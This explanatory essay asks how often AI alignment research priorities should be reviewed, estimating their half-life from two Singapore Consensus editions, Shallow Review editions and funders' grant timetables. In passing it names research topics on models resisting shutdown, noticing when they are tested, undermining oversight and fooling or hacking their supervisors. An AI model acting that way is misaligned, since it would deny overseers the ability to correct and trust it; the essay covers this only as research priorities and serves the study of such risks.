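# How Often to Review Research Priorities in AI Alignment

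## What a review cycle is and what its length decides

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines AI alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the emphasis currently tends to fall on behaviour. Alignment is a problem because developers train a modern model to score well on some objective instead of writing out its behaviour by hand, and what it learns can differ from what they intended. For example, a chatbot trained to win users' approval may learn to flatter them when its developers wanted it to help. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 list of research priorities from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, traces such failures to two sources that often combine: the objective leaves out part of what people wanted, or many different solutions satisfy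 it and training settles on one that breaks down in new conditions.

Researchers use "alignment" to mean different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three meanings: that a system reliably does its tasks, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that it does not pursue goals of its own against human interests and escape human control. These aims can conflict. Work that stops chatbots from stating falsehoods serves the first two, but a researcher who fears a takeover may object that it makes the system more competent without making it safer. Two panels can therefore disagree about priorities even when the field has not changed between their meetings.

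A research agenda is a line of work with shared aims or methods. One example is a family of techniques in interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The edges are untidy. According to *Methodology*, a page on how the editors of the Shallow Review compile their yearly map of technical AI safety, an agenda may owe its unity to similar methods, to similar aims, or just to who leads it and who works with whom. The editors sorted a year of work into about 70 agendas, splitting and merging as they went, and they expect to change the scheme again. (Funders also use "research agenda" as a title for documents that list their priorities. Those are prioritization documents, and the lines of work on the list are the agendas.)

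### How a list of priorities comes to steer money

In a prioritization exercise, experts systematically compare research directions and publish which ones deserve effort or money first. The published priorities affect funding only when a funder issues a call for proposals, inviting researchers to apply for grants, and uses those priorities to decide which applications to support.

The link between a research agenda and a call for funding is tightest when the funder writes both. Schmidt Sciences based the scope of its 2026 call on its own agenda and listed fit with that agenda first among its selection criteria, for grants of up to $5 million over one to three years. Applicants need not match a listed question exactly, but they must show that their work advances the agenda's objectives. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy named 21 research areas, expected to spend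 roughly $40 million over five months, and promised to prioritize applications in those areas. It starred its eight favourites and marked three others with a dagger to indicate a high bar. This gave researchers a reason to choose a starred project over a daggered one, whatever they thought of the projects' scientific merits.

Other research priorities are less closely tied to funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* is a joint call whose sponsors were inspired by three recent papers, including the foundation's own report on risks from interacting AI agents. The list from Bengio and Kankanhalli's group has an even weaker tie to funding. The group hopes the list will inform research funding, but no funder has to follow it.

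The cycle length is the time from one edition of such a document to the next, and it determines how long funders choose from the same list. If the list omits something important or backs something that no longer looks promising, the mistake lasts until the next edition unless someone corrects it sooner.

### Cycle length, production lag and the age of the evidence

People who debate how often to redo a document can easily talk past each other, because four different stretches of time are in play.

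The cycle length is the time between one edition and the next. The expert meeting for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) took place on 26 April 2025 and the next one on 18 and 19 May 2026, so the cycle is roughly a year. The production lag is the time from the last evidence collected for a document to its publication. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. The last answers arrived on 4 March 2025 and the results came out in May, a lag of two to three months.

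A document's period in force is the time during which people treat it as current guidance, and it need not match the review cycle. Schmidt Sciences states its priorities for 2026 alone. The UK AI Security Institute labels *Our Research Agenda* a "snapshot in time", which sets no end date. In *Our priority research areas*, the same institute listed the topics in scope for a grant programme and promised future versions of the list. The programme's first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, but the institute now says on the page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. A list can therefore stay online after the funding call it was written for has closed.

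For a reader, the age of the evidence when they use the document matters most. This age is the production lag plus the time since publication.

Suppose a panel stops taking in evidence in January, publishes its review in July, and publishes the next edition two years later. The production lag is 6 months and the cycle length is 24 months. A funder who consults the review on publication day relies on evidence that is 6 months old, while one who consults it just before the next edition appears relies on evidence that is 30 months old, though both are using the current edition. More generally, with a lag of *L* months and a cycle of *C* months, the evidence is *L* months old when an edition is published and *L* + *C* months old when it is replaced. If readers consult the edition evenly over the cycle, the average age is *L* + *C*/2 months.

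| Production lag | Cycle length | Age at first use | Age at last use | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 6 months | 30 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 24 months | 3 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | 24 months |

Cutting a month from the lag between evidence and publication makes the evidence a month fresher for every reader, whereas cutting a month from the review cycle does so only for someone reading just before the next review is published, and the average gain is half a month. The lag can be shortened only so far, and most groups will reach that limit long before they run out of ways to shorten the cycle. But halving the cycle means running the whole review twice as often, so it seems worth finding out what causes the lag before anyone proposes that.

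Researchers in medicine have measured the lag between searching the literature and publishing a review, and it is often long. In *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?*, Beller, Chen and colleagues (2013) sampled 300 reviews of medical treatments from 2009 to 2011. The median time from the last search to publication was 8.0 months, and about one review in ten took more than 18 months. They also cite an earlier analysis of 100 reviews, which found that new research had changed the conclusions of 7% of them by the day of publication. They argue that readers need the date of the last search, but only 47% of the abstracts gave it. The makers of an alignment document could print that date on the first page with almost no effort.

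Some documents have more than one such date. O'Brien and colleagues drew the first version of their list of areas mostly from a survey of the literature published in 2024. They then settled the list after talking to about 15 experts that October and November, and collected ratings up to March 2025. An area that emerged over that winter could appear only in the free-text answers, where respondents could name what was missing.

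### Staleness and authority

Old evidence is a problem only if it has stopped supporting a document's advice. A document's staleness is the share of its priorities that an informed panel would no longer endorse. If a document lists 20 priorities and the panel would now drop 5, its staleness is 25%, whether the evidence is six months or six years old.

The definition of staleness counts priorities that have gone bad but ignores those that should be on the list and aren't. In 2026, for example, the Singapore group gave societal resilience, meaning society's preparation for AI failures and misuse, its own section alongside the existing three. An addition like that can matter a great deal to a funder but adds nothing to measured staleness. People also mean different things by alignment, so a panel with a different idea of the goal could report mere disagreement as staleness. A fair measurement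 therefore has to keep the panel's outlook roughly constant.

Priorities in one document can also go stale at different speeds. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 recommendations that NICE, England's health guideline body, monitored continuously from March 2020. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before staff changed or withdrew it. Advice on drugs lasted 335 days, while advice on other treatments lasted 775. These figures measure staleness only roughly, because minor edits such as repaired hyperlinks counted as changes, but such edits made up only 163 of the 954 updates and withdrawals.

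In the same data, recommendations based on quantitative studies lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on the committee's consensus. Consensus advice may be more reliable, but it is at least as plausible that fewer studies appear that could overturn it. Lists of alignment priorities are based largely on expert judgement, so a priority's survival through several editions is weak evidence that it deserved to stay.

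Keeping a document current can conflict with giving it authority, which is the extent to which funders, governments and researchers act on it because of who made it and how. Even an up-to-date list has no influence if no funder trusts it. A document gains authority through wide consultation, panels, outside review of drafts and sign-off from the institutions whose cooperation it needs. These steps take months, during which the evidence becomes more out of date.

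The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues took months to run. They spent about three weeks on consultations and ran a pilot in December 2024. They invited 470 researchers on 21 December and sent reminders until 21 January. Some categories still had too few answers, so they invited 45 more people on 22 February and accepted responses until 4 March. They could have closed about six weeks earlier, after the January reminders, but with fewer answers in those categories. Even with the extension, 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and the importance score of the top-ranked area is based on three ratings. They advise treating the results as directional, and a funder who wanted firmer numbers would have had to wait longer.

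The trade-off depends on who has to be persuaded. A funder writing a list for its own grants already controls the money, so it can revise the list without asking anybody. Open Philanthropy described its 21 areas as biased towards what its grant evaluators knew, and warned that its priorities would probably change. The Shallow Review's editors, who give out no grants, had ten friends read the draft and then asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew. The Singapore group revised its text over several rounds of comments from more than 100 participants in 13 countries, because it wants rival companies and governments to accept the result.

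One way to reduce the conflict is to search the literature again just before publication, as Beller and colleagues note that medical groups do. This shortens the lag and keeps the review process intact. But if a document needs formal approval, anything added after sign-off lacks the approval that gave the rest its weight, so the writers must either leave late evidence out or go back to the signatories.

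Sometimes authority and freshness do not conflict, because a document loses authority when its readers know it is out of date, however many people approved it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) made this case about their own International AI Safety Report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report and issued a shorter update within the year, stressing that the update kept the expert input and the backing of 30 countries. Longer consultation adds authority up to a point. After that, readers start to notice the models and incidents that the text leaves out, and a faster process would make the document both more trusted and more current.

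### Assessing evidence and ranking research

How quickly a document becomes outdated depends partly on its type. An assessment sets out what researchers know and how sure they are. A ranking also orders research directions by how much they deserve support, which requires a goal, a budget and a time horizon as well as evidence. O'Brien and colleagues observe that several good overviews of the field, including the first International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus, do not explicitly rank research directions.

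The survey ranked research areas by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability, each rated from 1 to 5. Importance meant whether solving the area would significantly reduce the risk of harms above 100 deaths or $10 billion. Tractability meant whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The top area, which concerns how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Eight other areas, most of them in security engineering or in understanding models' inner workings, rated high on importance but low on tractability. Some of those eight might well rank higher if the same experts were asked to assume $100 million and five years.

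A ranking can become outdated without any new findings, because a funder's budget has grown or another funder has taken over an area. An assessment changes mainly when the evidence does, so a group that produces both has no strong reason to redo them on the same schedule.

Existing reviews differ in how well they serve as precedents for alignment. Every ten years, astronomers in the United States rank the projects they want government agencies to fund, with a midterm review in between. That ranking is the right kind of document for comparison, though a large telescope takes far longer to build than a typical alignment grant lasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, publishes an assessment every five to eight years. Its schedule is a good guide to how long government approval takes, but a poor guide to how often anyone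 should re-rank research, because the IPCC assesses literature and recommends no policy. The International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the Shallow Review appear yearly or faster and match alignment in subject and pace. But they are a mixture of maps of the field and priority lists, and a schedule that suits a map may be wrong for a list used to commit money.

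## Measuring how quickly alignment priorities go out of date

Deciding how often to review a document's priorities requires knowing how quickly they go out of date. The natural measure is their half-life, the time after which an informed panel would no longer endorse half of them. No alignment group seems to have asked a panel to reassess an old list. The nearest substitute is to compare two editions by the same group and calculate a half-life from the number of priorities the group kept.

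Suppose a share *s* of the priorities survives a gap of *t* months between editions. If priorities drop out at a constant rate, the half-life is

*H* = *t* × ln 2 ÷ (−ln *s*)

If 80% of priorities survive 12 months, for example, the half-life is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.223, or about 37 months. This assumes that priorities are dropped at a constant rate, so one that has been on the list for five years is as likely to be dropped in the next year as one added last month. That assumption may well be wrong for alignment, but checking it requires at least three editions of a list, and the Singapore Consensus has had two.

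### What survived between the two Singapore editions

The two expert meetings took place 387 days (12.7 months) apart. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has 57 topics, counting each bold title within a subsection, or the subsection itself if it has no bold titles. The main report that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 has 44, counted the same way. The table shows what happened to the original 57.

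| Fate by July 2026 | Topics | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kept under the same or nearly the same title | 24 | Includes scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability, data provenance and loss-of-control risk |
| Reworded, split or merged | 16 | Includes "Balancing competing preferences" and "Ethical and legal alignment", now a single topic |
| Title dropped, subject covered elsewhere | 8 | Metrology, conflicting preferences, off-switches, override protocols, containment, human-centric oversight, logging, assessment of risk-management frameworks |
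| Dropped, or left with a passing mention | 9 | Specification loopholes, stress-testing of specifications, harmful distillation, model editing, explainability, goals in AI systems, model organisms, modular systems, corrigibility |

Some of these classifications are borderline, and another reader would probably move three or four topics between rows. The new main report has no topic on off-switches, but a companion report on AI agents includes a principle called interruptibility, so off-switches count as covered elsewhere. Corrigibility, the study of how to make a system accept correction and shutdown, counts as dropped, although the section on loss of control mentions experiments on models that resist shutdown.

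Eight of the 44 topics in the new edition had no earlier topic to descend from:

- evaluation awareness, meaning that models notice when someone is testing them
- estimates of worst-case risk
- tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download, under realistic misuse
- safer AI agents
- trustworthy interaction between agents
- a cognitive science of AI models
- awareness of the systems that developers run internally
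- institutions for AI agents

A funder still using the 2025 list in July 2026 would have missed these eight priorities, which make up 18% of the current list. Staleness doesn't count such gaps, though in a growing field they may do more harm than outdated priorities.

Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth pillar, arguing that the growth in misuse and malfunctions shows that prevention is not enough. They also named three priorities that had become critical over the past year: misuse, the safety of open-weight models (which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models), and systems that resist or undermine oversight.

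Much of the fourth pillar is relabelled material from the 2025 edition, whose section on control already covered monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem and ended with a paragraph on resilience. The later edition moved this material and expanded it. The three critical priorities look more like real change, though mostly in emphasis. Protecting models from tampering took up one paragraph in 2025, and a year later open-weight safety had its own subsection. Counting titles misses this kind of change, because a topic that goes from minor to urgent scores the same as one that stayed the same.

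### The half-life and its error

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a loss.

| What counts as lost | Lost | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Any topic whose title disappeared | 17 of 57 | 25 months |
| Only topics dropped or left with a passing mention | 9 of 57 | 51 months |
| Numbered subsections with no counterpart | 3 of 25 | 69 months |

The three lost subsections covered metrology (the science of measurement), model editing, and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make flawed so they can test safety methods on them). Larger units are less likely to be lost, because a subsection remains as long as some of its contents do.

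The usual 95% interval for sampling error is about 16 to 41 months for the 25-month estimate and about 28 to 96 months for the 51-month estimate. Both ranges are too narrow because the calculation treats the 57 topics as independent, although one small group of writers reorganised them all together.

Two biases also affect the half-life estimate, in opposite directions. The 2026 edition updates the 2025 text, so a topic stays unless somebody removes it. For example, a passage on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) still refers readers to section 1.6, although the risk section now stops at 1.5. The overview of the development section still lists work on model editing, which no longer has a subsection. Some of the 24 "kept" topics may therefore remain only because nobody removed them, which would make the half-life look too long.

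On the other hand, a topic can lose its title just because the writers wanted a shorter list. In 2025 they cited a survey that found too little work on model organisms. A year later the topic was gone, without explanation. The experts are unlikely to have changed their minds about it in 13 months, and if they hadn't, counting it as lost makes the half-life look too short.

Two to four years is a reasonable central guess for topics of this size, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The organisers of the next meeting could measure this directly by giving participants the 2026 list, before they see a new draft, and asking which topics they would still endorse. This would take each person perhaps half an hour, and it would distinguish changes in participants' views from changes made in editing the list.

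### How medicine measures the same thing

Medical researchers avoid much of this trouble by deciding in advance what counts as out of date. In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews of treatments published between 1995 and 2005, searching newer evidence for two kinds of signal that a review needed updating. A quantitative signal was a change in statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, on a main outcome or mortality. A qualitative signal was a finding, such as new information about harm, that would alter a doctor's decision.

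The median review went 5.5 years without a signal, but 15% had one within a year of publication and 23% within two years. At a constant rate, a half-life of 5.5 years would give 12% after one year and 22% after two. By this rough check, the constant-rate assumption fits quite well, though somewhat more reviews had early signals than it predicts. The 7% of reviews that were already out of date on publication day, cited by Beller and colleagues, account for many of the signals in the first year.

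The speed also varied by subject. Reviews on cardiovascular topics reached a signal at 2.7 times the rate of the others. The COVID-19 recommendations that McFarlane and colleagues followed changed even faster. Their median life of about 24 months is close to the shortest Singapore estimate, but small edits counted as changes, so the match means little.

Alignment groups can't simply copy the method. In a treatment review, the question might be whether a drug lowers mortality, and a large new trial can overturn the answer. No single result can refute "scalable oversight deserves funding", because that claim has no outcome measure. Alignment groups could still borrow the practice of writing down, next to each priority, what finding would make them drop it.

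### Three editions of the Shallow Review

The Shallow Review has a third edition, unlike the Singapore Consensus, but it lists active work without ranking it. In the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. An agenda can meet that standard long after most experts have stopped recommending it.

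The number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. *Methodology* attributes the increase to a more thorough search and to growth in the field, which it puts at around 20% a year. At that rate, the 300 links of 2024 would have become 360, so roughly 440 of the 500 extra links came from something other than growth, most likely the wider search. For 2025, the editors ran a scraper over more than 3,000 links and went through the filtered results by hand. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had already widened the search to conferences and preprints to find work that never appeared on the field's usual forums. The link counts are therefore very weak evidence of how fast priorities change.

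The categories changed too. Gavin had divided the field into understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) mainly divides it into black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which looks inside the model. Control remains as an agenda under the black-box heading, so the change is smaller than it looks. Among the new sections, "Labs" is a directory of companies and not a sign of new research. The sections on character training, model specifications (documents that set out how a model should behave) and multi-agent work may reflect real growth, though a wider search could also have turned up work that already existed.

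Arb Research also keeps a "graveyard" of inactive work. Its two entries are half of Meta's FAIR laboratory and an agenda called the science of evals. A separate list has three organisations with no public output that year. Even five losses in a year, out of about 70 live agendas, would give a half-life of about ten years. But Gavin's impression in 2023 was that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he joined the field. If "completely" means that at least 90% had gone, the half-life was 18 months or less.

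These two figures measure different things. An agenda enters the graveyard when its last researcher leaves, while Gavin was probably thinking of what most people were working on. Only his figure is close to what a funder wants to know, but it comes from one person's memory.

Some agendas also disappear from these lists by mistake. A researcher whose work was listed in 2023 under "Social-instinct AGI" commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that it was missing, and an editor restored the section. In 2025 a commenter reported that three papers listed for the company AE Studio had invented titles, although the links led to real work, and that a listed critique did not exist. Anyone computing turnover from these lists should check each apparent loss with the people involved, as the editors did for most of the agendas they moved to the bottom in 2025.

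### Agendas that rose or fell within a year

A single line of work can change more suddenly than averages suggest. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it misbehave much more broadly. The Singapore edition prepared that spring already cited their paper as evidence that systems can act on values their developers did not expect. By the end of November, Arb Research had listed follow-up work from OpenAI that traced the effect to "persona" features inside the model. The finding remains important in 2026. Bengio and colleagues include generalised misalignment among the possible early warnings of loss of control, and their new topic on the cognitive science of models covers research on personas.

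In inoculation prompting, a remedy for a related problem, developers instruct a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn from this to behave badly in general. The 2025 review, which covers work up to 30 November, has a separate entry for the technique with four outputs. The 2026 Singapore edition has no topic on it, but this does not indicate a fall in priority, because the edition sorts research into 44 topics, which are too broad to list a single training technique separately.

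Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, lost one of their best-known supporters about three months after appearing in a review of the field. These are small networks that break a model's internal activity down into features that people can name. At the end of 2024, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gave the approach its own entry, with an estimated 10 to 50 full-time researchers and more than a dozen outputs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had been among the leading users of the approach, published negative results on practical tasks and announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

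The direction has held so far, although one team's decision does not settle the matter for the field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers an agenda that applies light tools, such as probes, to concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues noted that some developers now use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests, but still found it unclear whether the new techniques beat simpler ones.

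All three cases are consistent with a half-life of two to four years for topics. Interpretability appeared in both Singapore editions, though researchers changed their minds about which tools to use. The decision about sparse autoencoders may matter more to a funder than whether interpretability remains a listed priority, because applicants propose particular methods.

### Do fast capabilities mean fast-changing priorities?

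The usual argument for short review cycles starts from how fast AI is advancing. When Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 why an annual report was too slow, they cited a study that measured software and research tasks by how long a human would need to do them. From January to August, the longest tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours, so their length doubled at least every 4.4 months. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% over most of the same year.

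Growth has since shown up outside benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues wrote in a July 2026 report that new models with cyber abilities had abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They also warned that improving tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months.

The Singapore editions suggest that priorities turn over more slowly than task length grows. If task length had kept doubling every 4.4 months between the two meetings, it would have grown about sevenfold. Over the same period, the list lost between 16% and 30% of its topics, depending on the counting rule. Even if inertia kept a third of the outdated topics on the list, most of the list would still have been current.

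In this one comparison, rapid progress in capabilities added priorities but did little to retire old ones. At least five of the eight new topics follow fairly directly from what models can now do or where people use them: evaluation awareness, safer agents, interaction between agents, internal deployment, and institutions for agents. The nine topics that disappeared have no such common cause. More capable models don't make explainability or corrigibility less relevant, and if anything corrigibility should matter more.

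When capabilities jump, a list of priorities is more likely to be missing something than to be in the wrong order, so a quick review should look for what is missing. Re-ranking the existing priorities would take far longer and, on this evidence, change less.

However, capability growth can change how urgent a topic is without adding or removing it, as happened with open-weight safety. For someone dividing a fixed budget, that amounts to a change of priorities. The Singapore documents don't rank their topics or assign them money, so they can't show how often such changes happen. Repeated surveys with numerical ratings could measure this, and the expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues would serve as a baseline if someone ran it again.

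### Problems that outlast methods

The main argument against short cycles is that the core problems of alignment last while methods change. The best evidence is a list of 13 problems that the researcher known as davidad published in August 2023. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) reproduces the list and counts the agendas that could help with each problem. The editors had tagged agendas with the same problems in 2024, so the list stayed in use even though the review's categories changed and its number of links nearly tripled.

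| Problem | Agendas in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise outside the training conditions | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Nine other problems | 36 in total, from 0 to 8 each |

An agenda can count under several problems, so the numbers add up to more than 70. Twelve of the 13 problems still had at least one agenda after two years. Sparse autoencoders are a good example. The 2024 editors tagged them with the problems of fragile values and fooled supervisors, and both problems were still among the most popular after DeepMind's team had turned to other methods.

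However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because the tags are the editors' best guesses about which problems an agenda might help with if it succeeded. The researchers may not have had those problems in mind. The editors call the list noncanonical and say it reflects one view of the field. The list also fits some of the largest efforts badly. In 2024 the editors estimated that over 1,000 full-time staff worked on what they call iterative alignment, which means routinely adjusting models by optimising their outputs. Under "which problems could it help with", they wrote that this agenda implicitly questions the whole framing.

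The list has also stayed stable partly because of its scope. The Shallow Review leaves out misuse and resilience, two of the areas where the Singapore edition changed most. A list that included them might have gone out of date faster.

Broad problems last partly because they are broad. "Values are fragile and hard to specify" is as true now as in 2023, but almost any work on training could claim to address it, so it doesn't help a funder choose between two applications. A problem can also stay on a list when nobody is working on it. One of the 13, the worry that plans good enough to prevent catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand, had no agendas in 2025.

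The argument holds for problems, but it supports a long review cycle only for documents that list problems, and most documents that guide funding are more specific. Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas are about as specific as the Singapore topics, for which two to four years is the better guess. A call for proposals that names particular techniques goes out of date sooner. For example, a recommendation to work on sparse autoencoders made at the end of 2024 was out of date by March 2025.

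## Matching the cycle to the grants it guides

Updating a priority list can redirect only money that hasn't been promised yet, so how often to review depends on both how long grants commit money and how quickly priorities go out of date. Funding a large telescope can commit a funder for decades, whereas the alignment grants described here mostly last between six months and three years.

### The timetables of three funders

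Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, decides on applications in two steps. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which covered 21 research areas, it expected to answer a 300-word expression of interest within two weeks and to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Projects would typically run for six months to two years. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped raise its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

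These timings don't include drafting the call. MATS, a training programme that advertises places for junior grantmakers on the same team, says in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* that writing one section of a call usually takes a long literature review and opinions from many outsiders. Funders seldom publish how many months this adds.

Coefficient Giving's later moves changed how it looks for work and whom it backs more than how it ranks topics. It had hoped to keep a separate *Request for Proposals* on AI governance open indefinitely, but closed it in January 2026 and shifted staff towards looking for gaps themselves. By September 2026 it was also looking for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives through *Project Tailwind*.

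The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set a single deadline for all applicants in the first round of its Alignment Project. It opened the call on 30 July 2025 and planned to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November, 14 to 16 weeks later. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported the awards on 20 February, almost seven months after the call opened, though applicants may have heard sooner. The number of applications may explain part of the delay. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months for those AISI funded directly.

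The institute promised a second round of Alignment Project funding for summer 2026, then said a similar programme was unlikely that year. It had said future versions of its priority list would expand the areas covered only thinly. Without a second round, a new version would have had no Alignment Project money to guide.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) changed direction partway through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027 and develops mathematical methods for proving that systems are safe. On 2 April 2025, ARIA published *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the first call for an £18 million machine-learning track. By 28 November it had cancelled the track. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple (davidad, whose 13 problems appear in the Shallow Review) explained that the last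 four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the capabilities he had wanted from the track would soon arrive without it.

ARIA moved the £18 million to its verification tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she published as programme director in May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on its original approach had become less likely. The agency now accepts proposals for a cybersecurity call at any time and reviews them quarterly, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The teams it funds work in eight-week sprints.

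| Programme | From call to decision | Length of the work | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical call, 2025 | About 2½ months, plus the applicant's writing time | Usually 6 to 24 months | Later calls sought other kinds of work and applicant |
| AISI's Alignment Project, 2025 | 14 to 16 weeks planned, nearly 7 months to the announcement | 6 to 24 months | Second round unlikely in 2026 |
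| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Quarterly batches in the current call | Programme ends in December 2027 | £18 million moved to other work |

### How much money a review can move

Schmidt Sciences offers grants of up to three years in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, so a portfolio of three-year grants is a realistic example of one that turns over slowly. Suppose a funder awards such grants evenly through the year and keeps its budget constant. A third of the money comes free each year, so a yearly review can redirect at most a third of the portfolio, and a half-yearly review at most a sixth each time. On either schedule, the whole portfolio takes three years to turn over.

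In general, the share of grant funding that becomes available between two reviews is the cycle length divided by the grant length, up to 100%.

| Grant length | Free at each half-yearly review | Free at each yearly review | Free at each two-yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 months | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 36 months | 17% | 33% | 67% |

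A shorter cycle means that fewer grants go out under an old list. If a funder has a £60 million portfolio of three-year grants, £20 million becomes available each year. When something important changes at a random moment, the funder will on average award another £10 million before the next review if reviews are yearly, or £5 million if they are half-yearly.

Most of that money would still go to sound topics. The Singapore list lost between 16% and 30% of its topics in about 13 months. If a quarter of the topics drop out in a year and the funder has spread its money evenly, a yearly review would move about £5 million of the £20 million, or a twelfth of the portfolio, away from dropped topics. The review might move more if new topics deserve a large share, but a typical review would change much less than the ceiling of one third.

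Growing budgets raise these shares, because new money isn't tied to old decisions. In an extreme case, if all of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants had run for two years, the 2025 awards would have made up 77% of the portfolio at the end of that year, compared with 50% under a constant budget. The priorities in force when a budget jumps therefore shape the portfolio for years. Another jump may be under way. The *AI safety funder bulletin* of August 2026 estimates that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants will grow from $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026, although the funder had warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically.

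It also matters whether awards are spread evenly over time. AISI announced all 60 Alignment Project grants together, so a review shortly afterwards would have come too late for that round. ARIA awards grants in quarterly batches, so a new list of priorities can guide some funding every three months, though ARIA reserves the right to make no awards in a batch. Lightcone Commons, a new fund listed in the bulletin, also plans four rounds a year, with two months between the first deadline and the recommendations. A funder with one large call every two years gains little from a half-yearly review and would do better to finish one careful review just before the call opens.

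### What people lose when priorities change

When priorities change, researchers abandon unfinished projects and retrain, and their employers have to hire again. People whose work lasts longer than a grant have the most to lose. AISI pays for doctoral students' work on a project but won't cover a full four-year PhD, so a student who starts on a topic from one list of priorities will probably need more money later, perhaps from a funder using a different list.

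With the previous section's half-life of two to four years, a priority has roughly an 84% to 92% chance of outlasting a six-month project, a 50% to 71% chance of outlasting a two-year grant, and a 25% to 50% chance of outlasting a four-year doctorate. Reviewing less often would not improve these odds, because a topic goes out of date whether or not anyone publishes a new list. Researchers would just find out later. A doctoral student may still prefer that, since a supervisor can often steer a thesis towards a useful end without the funder's endorsement.

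Hiring can be difficult even within one grant. Before the Alignment Project's first deadline, an applicant complained that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit anyone, and that any delay would shorten the project. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment time in their plans. Its rules also exclude training costs because it expects teams to have the skills they need already. A laboratory that moves into a newly favoured area must therefore pay for the retraining itself. If the list of priorities changes every six months, a cautious laboratory may decide not to move.

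Other laboratories may instead rewrite their plans to match the funder's current priorities. Coefficient Giving gave them a reason to do so by starring some of its topics. Yet most applicants who reshape their work for a call receive no grant. In the Alignment Project, fewer than one application in 13 succeeded. Both funders weakened the incentive by accepting ideas outside their lists, and it is hard to tell how many applicants changed their plans to suit a call.

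Some investments also take years to show their value. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS. It was then a side project run by students, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder who re-ranked everything each year on recent results might have dropped it early. But this is one success, and the funder that supported it chose the example. We would also need to look at the grants that never proved valuable to judge whether patience is usually rewarded.

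A funder can, however, let existing grants run to their end and award new money according to the new list. ARIA did roughly this when it changed direction. It kept and enlarged the theory and tooling work, which Ammann describes as long-horizon bets, and cancelled a competition for money it had not yet awarded. ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months each preparing full proposals, and it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. At most, about 17 team-months of preparation still lost much of their purpose. That seems a small loss compared with £18 million, particularly as Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team.

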